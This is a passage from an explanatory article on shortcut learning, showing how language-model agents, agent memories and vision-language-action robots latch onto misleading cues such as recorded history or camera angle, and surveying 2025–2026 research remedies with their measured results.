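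Liu and colleagues also ran such a test. They replaced the task with a complete new one that made the next recorded action wrong, and kept everything else the same. For example, if the recorded agent selected a blue product and the new task is to select a red one, a model that still selects blue is following the context instead of the task. This error became more common in most settings as they trained models on recorded demonstrations.

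They also measured attention during this training, in which seven models learned to reproduce recorded responses to full task descriptions. For a fixed set of examples, they averaged the attention from the words of the response to each word of the task, over all layers and attention heads. Attention to the task fell overall during training, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention alone is weak evidence, since later words can carry information about the task, just as background patches in a vision transformer can carry information about the object. The errors after a change of task are more convincing because they show that the task had less influence on what the models did.

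A likely cause is that irrelevant cues help predict the actions in the training data, just as grass helps a classifier recognise cows. The model is trained to predict the recorded action. In the demonstrations, the recent history is often enough to predict that action, so checking the task lowers the training loss very little. Training the model to repeat the task before acting doesn't solve the problem. After such training, Qwen3-8B correctly repeated that it had to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original recording.

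### A loss that keeps the task relevant

To counter this, Liu and colleagues added a term to the loss that compares two tasks in the same context. L_src is the average negative log-probability per token of the recorded response, given the real task. L_rep is the same quantity when a similar but different task takes its place. Their ratio, ρ = L_rep/L_src, shows how much worse the recorded response fits the wrong task. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Training minimises

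ordinary loss + λ × average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ),

where ρ₀ is the ratio before training and λ is 0.3. The new term is zero as long as the ratio stays at or above its starting value.

Suppose L_src is 1.0 and L_rep is 1.5 before training, so ρ₀ is 1.5. If training lowers them to 0.20 and 0.22, the model predicts the response very well but hardly distinguishes between the tasks. The ratio is 1.1, and the penalty is 0.3 × (log 1.5 − log 1.1), or about 0.09. If they fall to 0.20 and 0.30 instead, the ratio is still 1.5, so there is no penalty.

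This raised the average success rate on task types the models hadn't seen in training from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B also repeated unsuitable recorded actions less often. Its clearest gain was in ScienceWorld, where its success rate rose from 25.4% to 32.3%. Its gains in the other two environments were about 4 points, similar to the variation between training runs.

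The replacement task has to be similar to the original. When the researchers chose it at random, success in ScienceWorld was 24.7%, no better than with ordinary training. If the request is to boil water, a recorded step towards putting a phone in a safe is already an unlikely response, so the model can tell the two tasks apart without attending to the details.

### Correlations in an agent's memory

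An agent can also pick up a misleading correlation without any change to its weights. Many agents save records of past tasks and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, in which an agent has often heated food. When a new heating task arrives, the agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right action. Both happen because the task is to heat something. If the agent learns to go to the microwave whenever its records mention one, it will go there even when the task requires something else.

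The researchers distinguish three sources of such correlations:

- **A recorded common cause.** Something in the data, such as the type of task, affects both what the agent retrieves and what it should do.
- **An unrecorded common cause.** A user's unstated preference, for example, may affect both without appearing in any record.
- **Selective storage.** Suppose an agent saves a record if the task succeeded or the request was unusual. Every ordinary request in its memory will then be one that succeeded, so ordinary wording will seem to predict success even if the two are unrelated.

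An agent can also strengthen a correlation in its memory by acting on it and saving the result, because the next search will then find one more example.

To measure the problem, the researchers looked for pairs of events in recorded tasks that were correlated but where neither caused the other, and built test questions around them. They used ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and a collection of long conversations. The table shows ALFWorld results for the language model Qwen3.6-27B with four memory systems. The last three columns give the percentage of test cases in which the agent relied on each kind of misleading correlation.

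| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 33.2 |
| Mem0 | 63.7 | 44.8 | 68.3 | 37.6 |
| G-Memory | 68.9 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 41.5 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 45.8 |

Every memory system made the agent more accurate on ordinary tasks but also more likely to follow a misleading correlation. Part of the increase in misleading behavior is unavoidable, because an agent without a memory has no misleading records to retrieve. But more useful memories were not always more misleading, since agents with A-Mem did better on ordinary tasks than agents with Mem0 or G-Memory and were also less likely to follow each of the three kinds of correlation.

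The second kind is the hardest to identify reliably. The method assigns a correlation to this group partly because the data record no path that would explain it. Statistical tests check these candidates, but some may still reflect a real link that nobody recorded.

The paper's remedy, CAMEL, works on the vectors that a memory system uses to find similar records. All the records that an agent saves during one step share the same surroundings, such as the room it is in. CAMEL subtracts the average of that step's vectors from each new one,

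h̃ = h − μ,

so that what remains mostly reflects the individual record. It decides whether to save a record by how new it is, not by whether the task succeeded, which addresses selective storage. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL also lowers the rank of records whose similarity to the query depends on features that vary mainly from one step to another.

In ALFWorld, using Llama 4 and the G-Memory system, CAMEL roughly halved reliance on recorded common causes, from 41.9% to 22.9%, and on selective storage, from 34.2% to 15.8%. Reliance on unrecorded causes fell from 57.6% to 38.3%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. Subtracting the shared surroundings could remove useful information when the room matters, but it didn't lower accuracy in this test.

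### Testing a memory with counterfactual questions

A simpler experiment isolates a single cue in the stored examples. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model six film reviews with their correct labels as its memory, and attached the tag "[!]" to every positive one. They then tested the model on a new negative review with the tag and a new positive review without it. A model that relied on the tag instead of judging the review would get both wrong. The team also ran the experiment with the labels reversed.

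The model's confidence did little to show which answers the memory had corrupted, because the confidence levels of right and wrong answers largely overlapped. Tran and colleagues instead compared the model's internal vectors for the stored questions with those for the altered ones, before the model answered. On the ranking measure used for the pneumonia network, where guessing scores 0.5, this method scored 0.92 when the tag was on the wrong reviews and 0.97 when it was missing, compared with 0.50 and 0.68 for confidence.

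The method needs access to the model's internals, and someone has to suspect the tag before they can write the altered questions. If the right answers are known, it is simpler to compare the model's answers with and without the tag.

Storing more examples can make the problem worse. The team stored examples of mathematics problems that linked a word with an operation, such as "younger" with addition, and then asked questions in which the same word called for subtraction. The error rate rose with the number of stored examples. When every example contains the same misleading correlation, each additional one makes the correlation look more reliable.

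### Why robots follow the camera view

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction should determine which task the robot performs, and the camera angle should affect only how it moves. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that models often choose the task based on the camera angle instead. In a simulator, they told three models to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of their training data.

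The data came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes drawn from many smaller datasets. Each dataset has a narrow range of tasks, rooms and camera positions. Xing and colleagues measured how similar the images were and found that each dataset had far less variety than ordinary image collections and overlapped very little with the others. A model can therefore recognise which dataset a scene came from and narrow down the task without using the instruction, much as the pneumonia network could use the hospital as a cue.

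The researchers expressed this with mutual information, I(u, v), which measures how much knowing the camera view v tells you about the task u. They divide it by the average uncertainty, or entropy H, of the two:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v)/(H(u) + H(v)).

This measure is 1 if the view and the task determine each other, and 0 if they are independent. If two datasets of equal size share no tasks or views, and task and view are independent within each dataset, the measure equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the task and view entropies of both datasets.

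If each dataset has one task and one view, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the instruction adds nothing. If each dataset has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The view still shows which dataset the scene came from, but that dataset has four tasks, so the model needs the instruction to choose between them.

Variety in training data helps only if it doesn't create new correlations. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues trained models on two groups of tasks with different camera views, then tested them with the views swapped. More variety within each group, or more similar views between groups, generally made the models rely less on the camera view as a cue. But when they increased the number of views from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own view, one model's success rate on the swapped combinations fell to zero.

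The researchers also tested π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on a real robot arm. They trained it on two tasks, each filmed by a different camera. When they swapped the cameras, the model succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task it had been trained on with that camera. They then added demonstrations of a third task, filmed by both cameras. Success with the swapped cameras rose to 75%, and the model stopped choosing its task based on the camera, although the new demonstrations didn't show either original task from the other camera.

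The third task links the two datasets because both cameras recorded it. If half of each camera's recordings show this shared task, the view no longer determines the task, and the measure falls from 1 to 0.4. When collecting new demonstrations isn't possible, software can redraw each scene as the other camera would have filmed it, which raised success to 55%.

### Different models, same demonstrations

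The training data don't fully determine whether a robot takes the shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own camera view. When they swapped the views, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it succeeded from the new view in only 10% of trials. Replacing only SmolVLA's vision-language component with an earlier version raised its shortcut rate to 45%.

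The team blocked attention one layer at a time and found that the camera view influenced the planned action early in the network. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but in π0 the correction was weak. Xing and colleagues suggest that differences between datasets also matter, because the pictures differ more than the instructions do and networks tend to learn simple, conspicuous features first.

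Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method called task scrubbing to make the agent rely more on the instruction than on the view. They add a small classifier that predicts the task from the visual features alone. Training improves the classifier while changing the visual features to make it fail. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| | Success, swapped views: ordinary | Success, swapped views: scrubbed | Wrong task attempted: ordinary | Wrong task attempted: scrubbed | Success, usual views: ordinary | Success, usual views: scrubbed |
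|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 | 26 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 44 |
| π0 | 0 | 48 | 99 | 0 | 70 | 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 28 | 66 | 45 |

The method worked least reliably on π0.5, a successor to π0. One of its three training runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%, and success on the usual views fell by 21 points. The researchers also chose the strength of the method partly by its performance on swapped views, which a developer without such a test couldn't do.

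Scrubbing doesn't erase the camera image from the network, since classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues think these features kept changing during training, which made the instruction a more stable cue. Simply penalising attention to the camera image was much less effective for π0, which still attempted the wrong task in 68% of trials.

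On a real robot, the team paired each task with a cup of a different colour and added a blue towel to the background of one task. When these cues contradicted the instruction, a SmolVLA model with the older vision-language component followed the cues every time after ordinary training, but followed the instruction every time after scrubbing. Each condition had one training run, and all the experiments involved only two tasks.

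### Showing the robot what matters

Another remedy is to show the model which parts of the picture are relevant. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had people mark the relevant objects and robot parts in recorded tasks. They trained a small network to produce masks that mark these regions, then trained robot models to attend to the marked regions. After training, the robot doesn't need the masks.

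In a simulated kitchen task with irrelevant objects added to the scene, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22% to 59%. On a real robot assembling a drawer with unused furniture parts nearby, the rate rose from 30% to 67% over 30 trials. These tests are weaker evidence about shortcuts than the swapped views, because the training data contained no planted correlation and the added objects may also have been in the robot's way. Success without the extra objects also improved, by 7 percentage points in the kitchen and 10 with the drawer.

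In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered the camera angle, background and lighting of recorded episodes and trained one encoder to produce similar vectors for every version of the same episode. A second encoder learned to represent the scene's appearance. The robot model then learned to predict the first encoder's vector for the next few moments, while training discouraged it from relying on the second encoder's information. The method didn't need people to mark relevant regions.

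In simulation with swapped camera views, success rose from 0% to 58%, and the score for attempting the wrong task fell from 0.73 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a real robot, success rose from 29.7% to 80.2%. A version that used the vector for the present moment instead of the future did about as well, at 83.3%, so removing the shortcut on the real robot didn't depend on predicting the future.

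On a broader test of visual changes, the method averaged 69.1%, against 57.7% for the best competing model. Most of its advantage came on tests with camera changes or image noise. When only the background changed, the competing model did better, scoring 93.6% to the method's 70.0%. The basic model, trained on the same altered episodes but without the two encoders, averaged 38.2%, so the altered episodes alone don't explain the improvement.

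Kim and colleagues caution that training a robot too strongly to ignore appearance can also remove useful information, because a part of the scene that is misleading in one task can be relevant in another, as with the illegally parked car.
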